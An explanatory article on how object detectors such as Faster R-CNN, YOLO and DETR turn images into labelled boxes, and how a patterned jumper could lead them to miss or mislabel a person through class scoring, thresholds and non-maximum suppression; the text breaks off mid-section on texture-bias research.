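# Why surface patterns can fool bounding-box object detectors

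## How does an object detector turn an image into labelled boxes?

An object detector is a program that draws boxes around the things in an image and gives each box a label. Each box is an upright rectangle called a bounding box, and each label comes with a confidence score from 0 to 1. Detectors sometimes choose the wrong label, such as "giraffe" for a person in a patterned jumper. They are used in cars, video surveillance and wildlife counts, and how much a wrong label matters depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

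Object detection differs from image classification and face recognition. An image classifier gives one label to a whole image. For a photograph of a woman walking a dog, it may output "dog", without the dog's position or any label for the woman. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes detection as stating that an object of a given class is present and localising it, and a detector has to do this for every object in the picture. Face recognition compares a face with stored faces to establish whose it is. The label "person" does not identify anyone, so a garment that removes or changes that label does not by itself hide its wearer from a face recognition system.

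A photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high shows a woman in a cream jumper with brown patches walking a dog down a street. Several kinds of detector can process this image. Their early calculations are much the same, and they differ mainly in how they produce candidate boxes.

### From pixels to features

The photograph enters the program as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network (CNN) processes the grid with small filters, commonly three pixels by three. A filter is a set of weights. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map:

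$$y(i,j) = b + \sum_{u,v} w(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. For example, sliding the one-row filter (−1, 0, 1) along a row of brightness values 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 gives the outputs 0, 9, 9, 0. The output is zero where the brightness doesn't change and large where dark meets light. Because the same weights apply everywhere, this filter marks every such border in the picture, whether it is on a zebra, a road crossing or a scarf.

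During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with human annotations, computes a loss (a number that grows with the error) and changes the weights in small steps that reduce it. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so their units can respond to combinations of edges and colours. To see what such units respond to, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, ran the units in their network's last convolutional layer over about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions with the highest values for each unit. The main text shows six of the 256 units as a representative sample. One responded to human faces, another to red blobs, and a third to both dog faces and arrays of dots. A single high value in a feature map can therefore come from an animal's face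 or from a pattern of dots, although these pictures do not establish how later layers use that value.

A unit's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it. With 3-by-3 filters, it is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three, and it grows faster when layers skip positions or merge neighbouring values. In the network of Girshick and colleagues, a unit in the layer just described had a receptive field of 195 by 195 pixels in an input of 227 by 227. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), which describes a later system, gives 171 pixels for one network and 228 for another, on images rescaled to 600 pixels on the shorter side. If the woman in the street photograph is 500 pixels tall, a 228-pixel field can cover her whole jumper and still miss her head and feet.

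In an object detector, layers called the backbone turn pixels into features, and layers called the head turn those features into boxes and labels. The backbone is usually trained on another task before it becomes part of a detector. Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels for whole images, then adapted it to detection, because photographs with hand-drawn boxes were scarce. The original versions of the other detectors described below also started from ImageNet training. Such detectors therefore start with features learned for whole-image classification, which further training adjusts.

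### Texture, shape and adversarial patterns

A texture is a surface pattern, such as stripes, fur or brickwork, whose statistics are the same throughout a region. For example, the stripes in two patches of a zebra's flank have similar spacing, contrast and direction, though no stripe in one patch exactly matches a stripe in the other.

Global shape is the outline and layout of a whole object, such as a giraffe's long neck above a sloping back and four thin legs. Local shape is the contour of a small part, such as a hoof, an ear or one brown patch on the hide. There is no sharp boundary between local shape and texture. Each patch has a contour, but many patches together form a texture, and a unit whose receptive field covers a handful of them may respond to either the contours or the texture. Knitwear can easily reproduce a giraffe's patches but can hardly reproduce its neck and legs.

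An adversarial pattern is one that someone has computed to make a model err. A giraffe print from a clothes shop is not adversarial, even if a detector mislabels the person wearing it, because nobody computed it to cause that error.

### How a program describes and compares boxes

Four numbers fix a bounding box: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, $x$ and $y$, and its width and height, $w$ and $h$. To measure how well two boxes $A$ and $B$ agree, researchers use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

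$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one lies 25 pixels to the right of the other. They share 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000, so the IoU is 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.6. A shift of 50 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33. Because IoU falls this quickly, a box that a person would call roughly right can have an IoU of 0.5.

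Most detectors do not produce the four numbers from nothing. They start from a reference box and predict a correction to it, a step called box regression. Ren and colleagues call their reference boxes anchors. With $x_a, y_a, w_a, h_a$ for the anchor and $x, y, w, h$ for the predicted box, the corrections are

$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a},\quad t_y = \frac{y - y_a}{h_a},\quad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a},\quad t_h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}$$

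The network outputs the four $t$ values, and the program computes the box from them. For an anchor centred at (500, 300), 200 pixels wide and 400 high, outputs of 0.1, −0.05, 0.2 and 0 move the centre to (500 + 0.1 × 200, 300 − 0.05 × 400) = (520, 280). The width becomes 200 × e^0.2, about 244, and the height stays at 400. Because the shifts are divided by the anchor's size, a correction of 0.1 moves the centre by a tenth of the anchor's width or height, whether the object is a distant dog or a bus in the foreground. The logarithm keeps the box's width and height positive.

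### Two stages: propose regions, then label them

R-CNN, the system of Girshick and colleagues, first uses an older algorithm, selective search, to propose about 2,000 regions per image by merging small neighbouring areas with similar low-level features. It then stretches or squeezes each region, along with a thin margin of its surroundings, to 227 by 227 pixels and runs the CNN on it. The CNN outputs 4,096 numbers, which a separate linear classifier for each class turns into a score. In the street photograph, some proposals would enclose the woman and others only her torso or a sleeve, and each would get its own scores. The resizing also discards proportions, since a tall, narrow region and a low, wide one both reach the network as squares.

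Running the deepest version of the network 2,000 times takes 47 seconds per image. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) instead runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image and then cuts the regions out of the resulting feature map. To make regions of different sizes uniform, it divides each one into a grid of, for instance, 7 by 7 cells and keeps only the largest value of each feature in each cell. The head turns these pooled values into two outputs. One is a set of probabilities for the object classes and "background", which the softmax function makes add up to one. The other is four box corrections for each class, so the same region gets slightly different boxes as a person and as a giraffe. Detection time fell to 0.3 seconds per image, not counting the time taken to propose regions.

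That left the proposals as the slow part. Ren and colleagues measured that selective search took about 1.5 seconds of a total of 1.8. Their Faster R-CNN replaces it with a small region proposal network that runs on the shared feature map. This network slides a 3-by-3 window over the map and considers nine anchors at every position, in three sizes and three proportions. For a photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the map has roughly 60 by 40 positions, which makes about 20,000 anchors. The network gives each anchor four box corrections and an objectness score, the estimated probability that it holds an object of any training class rather than background. During training, an anchor counts as a positive example if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7 (or if no other anchor fits that box better) and as a negative one if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. The remaining anchors have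 no effect. After the program has removed near-duplicates, a few hundred top-scoring regions go to the head of Fast R-CNN, which labels them as before. With this network, proposals took 10 milliseconds and the whole detector about 200.

Ren and colleagues also measured how much each output of the proposal network contributes by switching it off while keeping the labelling stage fixed. They tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 classes, and scored the results in mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure. With 100 proposals per image, picking regions at random instead of by highest objectness cut the score from 55.1% to 44.6%. With 300 proposals, using uncorrected anchors cut it from 56.8% to 52.1%. Objectness matters most when few regions pass to the next stage, and regions that aren't passed on never get a class score.

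Ren and colleagues point out that their network can predict boxes larger than its receptive field, since the extent of an object can often be guessed from its middle. In the photograph, the woman's middle is mostly covered by her jumper.

### One stage: boxes and labels together

YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), uses a single network to predict all its boxes at once, without a separate proposal stage. It resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. For each cell, the network predicts two boxes, each described by five numbers (position, size and a confidence), and one set of probabilities for the 20 PASCAL VOC classes. That makes 30 numbers per cell and 98 boxes per image. Training assigns each annotated object to the cell that contains the object's centre, which for a person standing upright is around the hem of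 a jumper. Each cell's predictions can draw on the whole image, because the last layers connect every output to features from all of it. Redmon and colleagues credit this wider context for YOLO mistaking background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN did.

The box confidence is meant to equal the probability that there is an object, times the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. No true box exists for a new image, so the network has to estimate this product from the pixels. Multiplying it by the class probability gives the final score:

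$$\Pr(\text{class}_i \mid \text{object}) \times \Pr(\text{object}) \times \mathrm{IoU} = \Pr(\text{class}_i) \times \mathrm{IoU}$$

A YOLO score combines how likely the label is with how well the box fits. Girshick's score for a region is the class probability alone. A score of 0.6 therefore means different things in the two detectors, and in neither does it mean that six in ten such boxes are correct. Finding the success rate requires counting correct boxes on annotated images, and a rate measured on ordinary street clothes may not hold for animal prints.

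The 2015 design allows one set of class probabilities per cell, which makes it weak on small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, loosen this. Their network predicts boxes on three grids of different fineness, and each cell of each grid yields three boxes with their own labels. Every box comes with 4 box numbers, 1 objectness score and 80 class scores. At the smallest input size they report, 320 by 320 pixels, the grids measure 10, 20 and 40 cells a side, which gives 6,300 boxes. YOLOv3 uses reference boxes too and obtains nine of them by clustering the annotated boxes of the training set, from 10 by 13 pixels up to 373 by 326. For a cell whose corner lies at $(c_x, c_y)$ and a reference box of width $p_w$ and height $p_h$, the box is

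$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x,\quad b_y = \sigma(t_y) + c_y,\quad b_w = p_w e^{t_w},\quad b_h = p_h e^{t_h}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the centre of the box cannot leave its cell. The detector computes width and height as Faster R-CNN does.

YOLOv3 also drops the softmax and computes each class score independently, so the scores need not add up to one. Redmon and Farhadi chose this for datasets whose labels overlap, such as "woman" and "person", but the scores are computed the same way for classes that do not overlap, so a single box can score high for both "person" and "giraffe".

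### Transformers: a fixed set of answers

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduces DETR, a detector that uses no anchors or grid cells. DETR still uses a CNN as its backbone, which shrinks the street photograph to a map of about 31 by 19 positions. A transformer, a kind of network first built for machine translation, then processes the map. Its main operation, attention, updates each element of a sequence with a weighted sum of information from all the others. The first half of the transformer, the encoder, uses attention to update each map position with information from every other position. The second half, the decoder, updates a fixed set of 100 learned vectors, called object queries, with information from the map and from one another. From each query, the head computes one box, in coordinates relative to the whole image, and one label,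 which may be "no object".

What keeps two queries from both producing the woman is the training procedure. For each training image, an algorithm pairs every annotated object with exactly one of the 100 predictions, in the combination that has the lowest total cost. For an object of class $c$ with box $b$, the cost of pairing it with a prediction is

$$-\hat{p}(c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}(b, \hat{b})$$

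where $\hat{p}(c)$ is the predicted probability of the right class and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}$ measures how far the predicted box is off, through the differences in coordinates and a variant of IoU. Suppose one query yields "person" with probability 0.8 and a box error of 0.3, and another yields "person" with 0.7 and an error of 0.5. The costs are −0.5 and −0.2. The woman goes to the first query, provided that the dog is a poor match for both. The second query should then have produced "no object", and its 0.7 for "person" adds to the loss. Over many images this drives the queries towards one box per object.

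On the COCO benchmark, DETR and a carefully retrained Faster R-CNN of similar size both scored 42.0 points of average precision. DETR did better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) but worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). Carion and colleagues think the gain on large objects probably comes from the exchange of information across the whole image. They also plotted the decoder's attention and found it mostly on the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. This might suggest that such a model depends less on what covers the middle of a body, but they did not test the idea, and attention weights are weak evidence about which pixels determine a label.

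In the same paper, Carion and colleagues tested DETR on an artificial image of 24 giraffes, more than the 13 that any training image contained. DETR found all 24, which suggested to them that no query specialises strongly in one class.

DETR was slow to train. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) restricted attention to a small set of sampled points around a reference position, and reported better results than DETR, including on small objects, after a tenth as much training.

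Recent reviews and teaching texts suggest that all three designs remain current. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) calls Faster R-CNN a leading choice where accuracy matters most, such as in autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses DETR as its example of detection with transformers. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) describes YOLOv3 as still the most popular of the many YOLO versions six years after its release. None of these sources counts the detectors at work in cameras and cars, so they don't show which versions are most common there in 2026.

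### From thousands of boxes to a few

YOLOv3 computes 6,300 or more boxes for one photograph, and almost all of them are useless. The program removes them with two simple rules. The first deletes every box whose score is below a threshold that the user sets, often between 0.25 and 0.5. Raising the threshold removes more false boxes but also loses more real objects.

Many of the remaining boxes are near-copies of one another because neighbouring anchors or cells respond to the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box left until every box has been kept or deleted. R-CNN and Fast R-CNN run NMS separately for each class.

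Suppose a detector of this type produces four heavily overlapping boxes around the woman in the patched jumper: "person" at 0.92, "person" at 0.81, "giraffe" at 0.60 and "person" at 0.12. A score threshold of 0.5 deletes the last one. NMS within the class "person" deletes the box at 0.81, because the box at 0.92 covers nearly the same area. The giraffe box stays because no other box has that label. The final picture shows two boxes on one woman, and an onlooker may well remember only the giraffe box. NMS across all classes would have deleted the giraffe box. A score threshold of 0.7 would have deleted it too, but would also delete a correct box around a dog with a score of 0.65.

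How much NMS matters depends on the detector's design. Redmon and colleagues found that it added two to three percentage points of accuracy to the first YOLO, whose grid already limits duplicates. They considered it more critical for R-CNN. DETR is designed to work without NMS. When Carion and colleagues applied it to DETR's final output, accuracy fell slightly because NMS deleted some correct boxes.

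### How researchers score a detector

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, say "giraffe", all the giraffe boxes that the detector produced on a set of test images are checked in order, from the highest score down. A box counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated giraffe reaches a set value, traditionally 0.5, and no earlier box was matched to that giraffe. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all annotated giraffes that the detector has found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

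Suppose a test set contains two giraffes and the detector outputs three giraffe boxes. Ranked by score, the first box correctly marks one giraffe, the second is wrong, and the third correctly marks the other giraffe. Precision is 1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. Adding a hundred false giraffe boxes with lower scores would not change this result, because both giraffes are found before any of those boxes are counted.

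Redmon and Farhadi argue that only the order of the boxes within each class affects mean average precision (mAP), so two detectors can both get a perfect score even if a user would find the output of one of them absurd. In a practical example, Carion and colleagues replaced each "no object" prediction in DETR's benchmark results with the second most probable class and its score. This raised average precision by two points compared with leaving those predictions out, but on a street camera with no score threshold it would cover the picture with spurious boxes.

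The COCO benchmark is stricter about position because it averages a detector's score over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Under that rule, YOLOv3 drops from 57.9 to 33.0. Redmon and Farhadi object that emphasizing the fit of the box puts less weight on the label, and that people notice a wrong label sooner than a slightly shifted box. The objection has some merit for errors like the giraffe in the jumper. A detector can rise in the rankings by drawing tighter boxes without labelling them more accurately.

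### COCO and its 80 classes

Many detectors take their labels from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset that Lin and colleagues published in 2014. They wanted pictures of things in ordinary surroundings rather than catalogue views, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" and paid online workers to annotate the images. Eight workers per image marked which categories were present, eight more marked every instance, and one traced each instance's outline, which others then checked. The work took over 70,000 hours. Lin and colleagues reported 2.5 million labelled instances in 328,000 images. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives 1.5 million instances and more than 200,000 labelled images for the dataset as released. People are by far the most common category, with nearly 270,000 of the 886,000 instances in the 2014 training and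 validation images.

Lin and colleagues drew up 272 candidate categories from an earlier benchmark, lists of common words, and the names that children aged four to eight gave to objects around them. The researchers then voted based on how common, useful and varied the categories were, and chose 91. They wanted everyday names, so the list includes "dog" but no breeds. It also leaves out parts of objects, such as faces and hands. The release covered 80 of the 91. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were among those omitted, because the photographs contained too many of them to outline.

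Ten of the 80 classes are animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. Clothing is less well covered. The list includes "tie", along with bags and umbrellas, but not "shirt", "scarf" or "jacket", which were among the 272 candidates.

A detector can only choose labels from a fixed list. With COCO's classes, it outputs 80 class scores, plus some way to express that a region holds no object. Annotators outlined a clothed person as one object, so in training a worn jumper is part of a region labelled "person". The detector has no score for "jumper" or "fabric with a giraffe pattern". If the features from the woman's torso yield a low score for "person" and a middling one for "giraffe", the detector has no more accurate label for the box.

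## At which steps can a surface pattern change the result?

A patterned jumper can spoil the result for the woman in the street photograph in four ways. The detector can miss her and draw no box around her. It can label her box "giraffe" instead of "person". It can add a giraffe box while keeping the person box. Or it can keep the right label but move the box, for instance by shrinking it to the jumper. A relabelled person and an extra giraffe box look much alike on a screen, but relabelling lowers a program's count of people by one, while the extra box leaves the count correct.

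A pattern can interfere at five steps, and most of the errors can arise at more than one of them:

| Step | What can go wrong | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | The region scores as background | Missed person |
| Class scores | "Giraffe" rises or "person" falls | Relabelled person, extra giraffe box or missed person |
| Score threshold | The person score ends up just below it | Missed or relabelled person |
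| NMS | A giraffe box outscores and deletes the person box | Relabelled person |
| Box regression | The corrections to the reference box change | Moved box |

### How benchmarks count these errors

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts detector errors a little differently, by label and by overlap with the annotated boxes. A giraffe box is a classification error if its IoU with the woman's annotated box is at least 0.5. With an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, it is wrong in both label and place, and below 0.1 it is a background error. A person box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error. The remaining types are duplicates and missed objects. A giraffe box that fits the woman well is a classification error whether or not there is also a person box, so this scheme does not separate relabelled people from extra giraffe boxes.

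Bolya and colleagues measured how much mean average precision rose when they corrected all errors of one type. They tested Mask R-CNN, a descendant of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, which scored 61.7 on COCO at an IoU requirement of 0.5. Correcting missed objects added 7.0 points, localisation errors 6.2, background errors 4.1, classification errors 3.3, boxes with both a wrong label and poor placement 1.2, and duplicates 0.2. On ordinary photographs, correcting wrong labels on well-placed boxes therefore improved this detector's score less than half as much as correcting missed objects. These figures are averages over 80 classes, so they are weak evidence about people in animal prints.

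Some of the errors are also open to dispute. Of the 100 most confident background errors that Bolya and colleagues examined, 50 came from bad annotations, such as unmarked objects. They also ask whether a mannequin should count as a person, or a sculpture of a cat as a cat. The same question arises for a jumper with a whole giraffe knitted on the front, but not for one with only the patches, because it doesn't depict a giraffe.

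A missed person is harder to study than a wrong box, because a missed object has no box whose features could be examined. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses a detector's internal features to estimate how likely each box the detector draws is to be wrong, so it has to count missed objects separately.

### Objectness

Objectness does not depend on a region's class, and COCO's classes include both giraffes and people, so both count as objects. There is therefore no obvious reason for Faster R-CNN's proposal network to discard a region with a giraffe pattern, and the pattern may even raise the region's objectness. The woman is lost at this step only if a pattern makes her look like background, which some of the computed patterns discussed later are designed to do.

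YOLOv3 also has a separate objectness output. Suppose a program multiplies it by the class scores, as the first YOLO did. With an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.95, the woman's "person" label scores 0.86. If a pattern lowers objectness to 0.2, that label drops to 0.19, and even a giraffe score of 0.99 yields only 0.20. A threshold of 0.25 removes both labels, and with objectness this low, the program misses the person whatever the class scores are.

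Newer versions of YOLO don't have this output. Ultralytics, a company that develops YOLO models, publishes code for its detectors in which each candidate consists of four box numbers and one score per class. A person disappears from these detectors' candidates only if the person score falls or another class's score overtakes it.

### Class scores: softmax and sigmoid

The head of a detector first computes a raw score $s$ for each class, which can be any number, and then converts it into a value between 0 and 1. Two conversions are common, the softmax and the logistic function $\sigma$, also known as the sigmoid:

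$$\text{softmax: } p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} \qquad\qquad \text{sigmoid: } p_c = \sigma(s_c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_c}}$$

Softmax divides by a sum over all classes, including background, so one class's probability can rise only if the combined probability of the others falls. The sigmoid converts each raw score separately.

In an invented example, a detector has two classes, "person" and "giraffe". When the woman wears a plain jumper, the region that fits her has raw scores of 3 for "person", −2 for "giraffe" and 0 for background. Changing into the patched jumper raises the giraffe score to 4.5 and leaves the other two unchanged.

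| | Person | Giraffe | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain jumper, raw score | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Plain jumper, softmax | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Plain jumper, sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.12 | – |
| Patched jumper, raw score | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Patched jumper, softmax | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Patched jumper, sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.99 | – |

With softmax, "person" drops from 0.95 to 0.18 although its raw score has not changed. A threshold of 0.5 then removes it, and the detector labels the region a giraffe. With the sigmoid, "person" stays at 0.95 and "giraffe" gets 0.99, so both labels pass the threshold.

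Softmax can also cause the detector to drop the region altogether. If the pattern raises the raw giraffe score only to 3, the same as the person score, each class gets 0.49 after softmax and neither passes a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold makes this more likely. At 0.7, neither label passes for any raw giraffe score between about 2.0 and 3.9. The woman then counts as missed, even though the detector gives background a score of less than 0.04.

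The example assumes that the pattern doesn't change the raw person score. Real networks compute all raw scores from the same features, and a pattern that covers half a body may well lower the person score too. At a threshold of 0.25, a sigmoid detector misses the woman only if her raw person score falls from 3 to below −1.1. In a softmax detector, she loses the "person" label if the raw giraffe score rises to just above 4, even if her raw person score stays at 3.

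Fast R-CNN uses softmax and YOLOv3 uses sigmoids, but a detector's number of stages does not determine which it uses. The PyTorch user forum thread *Discussion for efficient way of post processing algorithm in SSD model* quotes code for SSD, a one-stage detector, that also applies softmax. Ultralytics' *detection head* describes a current YOLO model with 8,400 candidate boxes and 80 sigmoid scores for each.

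### Which labels the program keeps

A line of code that runs after the network has finished also affects whether the patched jumper gets one label or two. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.modeling.roi_heads.fast_rcnn*, which implements the labelling stage of Faster R-CNN, keeps every class whose score for a region exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the region in the example gets only the label "giraffe". At 0.1, it gets both "giraffe" at 0.81 and "person" at 0.18, even though the detector uses softmax.

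By default, the Ultralytics code does the reverse and keeps only the highest class score for each candidate. With sigmoid scores of 0.95 for "person" and 0.99 for "giraffe", it outputs only "giraffe" and discards the strong person score that sigmoid scoring had preserved. Both labels appear only if the user turns on the multi_label setting or if a neighbouring candidate scores higher for "person" than for "giraffe".

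Ultralytics sets its default confidence threshold at 0.25. Its training course advises lowering the threshold where missing an object has serious consequences, such as in warehouse safety monitoring, and raising it where users would see false alarms. For the woman in the patched jumper, a lower threshold makes the detector less likely to miss her but more likely to add a giraffe box.

### A region that covers only the jumper

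The scores so far are for a region that fits the whole woman. Detectors also score smaller regions, and in one that covers just the jumper, "giraffe" competes with "background" instead of "person". Suppose the woman's annotated box is 100 pixels wide and 300 high, and the jumper fills a 100 by 100 square in the middle. The IoU of the two is 10,000 / 30,000 = 0.33. Girshick trained Fast R-CNN using regions with an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box as examples of that box's class, and regions with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 as examples of background. This training therefore pushes the network to label a region that contains only a torso as "background".

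In an invented example, the raw scores for such a region might be 0.5 for "person", −2 for "giraffe" and 2 for background. Softmax then gives background a probability of 0.81, and the detector reports nothing for the region. If the patches raise the giraffe score to 3, the probability of "giraffe" rises to 0.69 and background falls to 0.25, so the detector reports a small giraffe box on the woman's chest. The pattern has to raise the giraffe score above the background score, but it does not have to weaken the person label, because the evidence for "person" comes from a different, larger region. An extra giraffe box could plausibly arise this way in a detector trained like this, though Girshick did not test patterned clothing.

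### NMS with and without regard to class

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) determines whether the detector keeps the giraffe box along with the person box. The small box on the chest has an IoU of 0.33 with the person box, below the usual limit of 0.5, so it stays whether or not NMS runs separately for each class. A giraffe box 100 pixels wide and 250 high, covering the woman from the neck down, has an IoU of 25,000 / 30,000 = 0.83 with the person box, well over the limit. NMS keeps both of these boxes if it runs separately for each class, but removes the one with the lower score if it ignores class.

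Class-agnostic NMS, which ignores class when it removes overlapping boxes, can therefore help or harm. It removes the false giraffe box whenever "person" scores higher. If "giraffe" scores 0.99 and "person" scores 0.95, it removes the woman's correct box instead, so she is labelled only as a giraffe rather than as both a person and a giraffe.

Class-wise NMS, which Fast R-CNN uses, is the norm. *Soft-NMS* (2017), which proposes a gentler alternative to deleting boxes, describes it as standard practice, and Facebook uses it with a default limit of 0.5. PyTorch documents *torchvision.ops.batched_nms* as never comparing boxes of different categories. Programs often keep classes separate by shifting their boxes apart. Before running NMS, Ultralytics multiplies the class number by 7,680 pixels and adds the result to the box's coordinates, so boxes of different classes cannot overlap. MMCV, a computer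 vision library, shifts boxes in the same way. Both programs let the user turn the separation off.

| Detector | Class scores | Labels kept per candidate | NMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN (Girshick) | Softmax with background | A score for every class | Class-wise |
| Faster R-CNN code (Facebook) | Softmax with background | Every class above the threshold | Class-wise |
| YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi) | Sigmoids, plus objectness | Several possible | Not specified in the paper |
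| Recent YOLO code (Ultralytics) | Sigmoids, no objectness | Highest class only, by default | Class-wise by default |

Lowering the overlap limit is another way to remove the small giraffe box. At a limit of 0.3, class-agnostic NMS would remove it because its overlap with the person box, 0.33, exceeds the limit. But a lower limit can also remove a correct box when two people stand close together. The Ultralytics course recommends raising the limit, for example from 0.5 to 0.7, when NMS removes correct boxes for neighbouring objects in crowds.

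Like DETR, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 can run without NMS, which Ultralytics calls end-to-end mode. In this mode, Ultralytics' published code filters the results only by a score threshold, an optional choice of classes and a cap on the number of boxes. Since version 8.4.8, Ultralytics has applied the option to ignore class inside the network's head when no separate NMS step follows.

### Changes to the box

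Even without NMS, a surface pattern that changes the label can also change the box, because Fast R-CNN has separate box corrections for each class. The training loss adjusts only the corrections for the annotated class, so the giraffe corrections are fitted only to regions that contain giraffes. Suppose a region of 100 by 300 pixels fits a woman exactly, and the person corrections are all 0. If the detector labels her a giraffe, and the giraffe correction for width is 0.5 while the others are 0, the box becomes 100 × e^0.5, or about 165 pixels wide, and its IoU with the correct box is 0.61.

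Recent YOLO code predicts one box per candidate, shared by all classes, so changing the label alone does not move the box. A pattern may still shift the box, because the detector computes the box coordinates and the class scores from the same image. If the person box shrinks from 300 to 140 pixels in height, its IoU with the annotated box is 0.47. A benchmark that requires 0.5 then counts the box as a false positive and, if no other box matches, the person as missed.

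Such a shift is easy to overlook. Redmon and Farhadi quote a finding by Russakovsky and colleagues that people have surprising difficulty telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. How much the shift matters depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues point out that a robot needs exact positions to grasp objects, whereas someone looking for tumours can correct the position by hand if the detector has found the tumour.

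### Why one wrong label is easier to produce than a missed person

Most detectors score many overlapping candidates for the same object. Ren and colleagues note that a single annotated box can turn several anchors into positive examples. *Soft-NMS* points out that nothing in the labelling stage forces the network to use a single region per object. Ultralytics marks several grid cells near each object as positive during training, which leaves several overlapping boxes for NMS to filter.

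At Girshick's training limit of 0.5, a region of the woman's own size can be shifted up to 33 pixels sideways or 100 pixels up or down from her and still count as an example of a person. Some of these regions contain more of her head and others more of her legs. Even if the pattern relabels most of them, the detector will output the person box as long as one remaining candidate scores above the threshold and NMS is class-wise. An extra giraffe box also needs only one candidate, so having many candidates gives the pattern more chances to add a false box.

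Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 candidates cover the woman, and that each has a 50% chance of losing the person label and a 5% chance of producing "giraffe" above the threshold. If the candidates behaved independently, the detector would lose her in about one case in a million ($0.5^{20}$) but would produce at least one giraffe box in 64% of cases ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). This asymmetry depends on independence, and neighbouring candidates are far from independent because they share most of their pixels and nearly all of them contain the jumper. If all 20 always behaved alike, she would vanish in 50% of cases and a giraffe box would appear in only 5%. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, but the sources above do not measure how often a print changes all the candidates at once.

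Class-agnostic NMS weakens the protection that comes from having several candidate boxes per object. A single giraffe box with the top score deletes every person box that overlaps it by more than the limit, so 19 correct person boxes may not help. Detectors trained to make one prediction per object also have fewer backup predictions. If a pattern relabels the one DETR query responsible for the woman, the others may all output "no object".

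The number of candidates YOLO26 produces per object can depend on the device. According to Ultralytics, several export formats, including those for Edge TPU and some Qualcomm chips, fall back to the version with many candidates per object when the chip's software lacks the necessary operations. The same trained model may then have spare candidates for a person on one camera and hardly any on another.

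## Do convolutional networks recognise objects by texture?

The examples in the last section work only if brown patches on a jumper raise the raw score for "giraffe". Whether they do depends on which features of an image the network has learned to use, such as surface pattern or outline. Most experiments on this question use image classifiers, which are easier to test than detectors because they give one answer per image. The results are relevant to detectors too, since many detector backbones are first trained as classifiers on ImageNet.

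CNNs could recognise pictures with scrambled shapes and intact textures, but they did badly on sketches, which keep shape but lack texture. These findings didn't fit the usual account, in which a CNN's early layers respond to edges, later layers to parts such as wheels, and the last layers to whole objects. On that account, a detector would be unlikely to mistake a person in a giraffe print for a giraffe, because the person has the wrong outline.

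### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by texture, using "cue conflict" images, whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan".

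The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle, cat and truck. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur. For man-made objects, they mostly used many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only photographs that all four of their CNNs classified correctly, so that a network could in principle recognise both the objects and the textures.

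An algorithm called style transfer then merged an object photograph with a texture photograph. It describes the texture by the features that a CNN computes from it. If $F_i(p)$ is the value of feature $i$ at position $p$, the algorithm calculates

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

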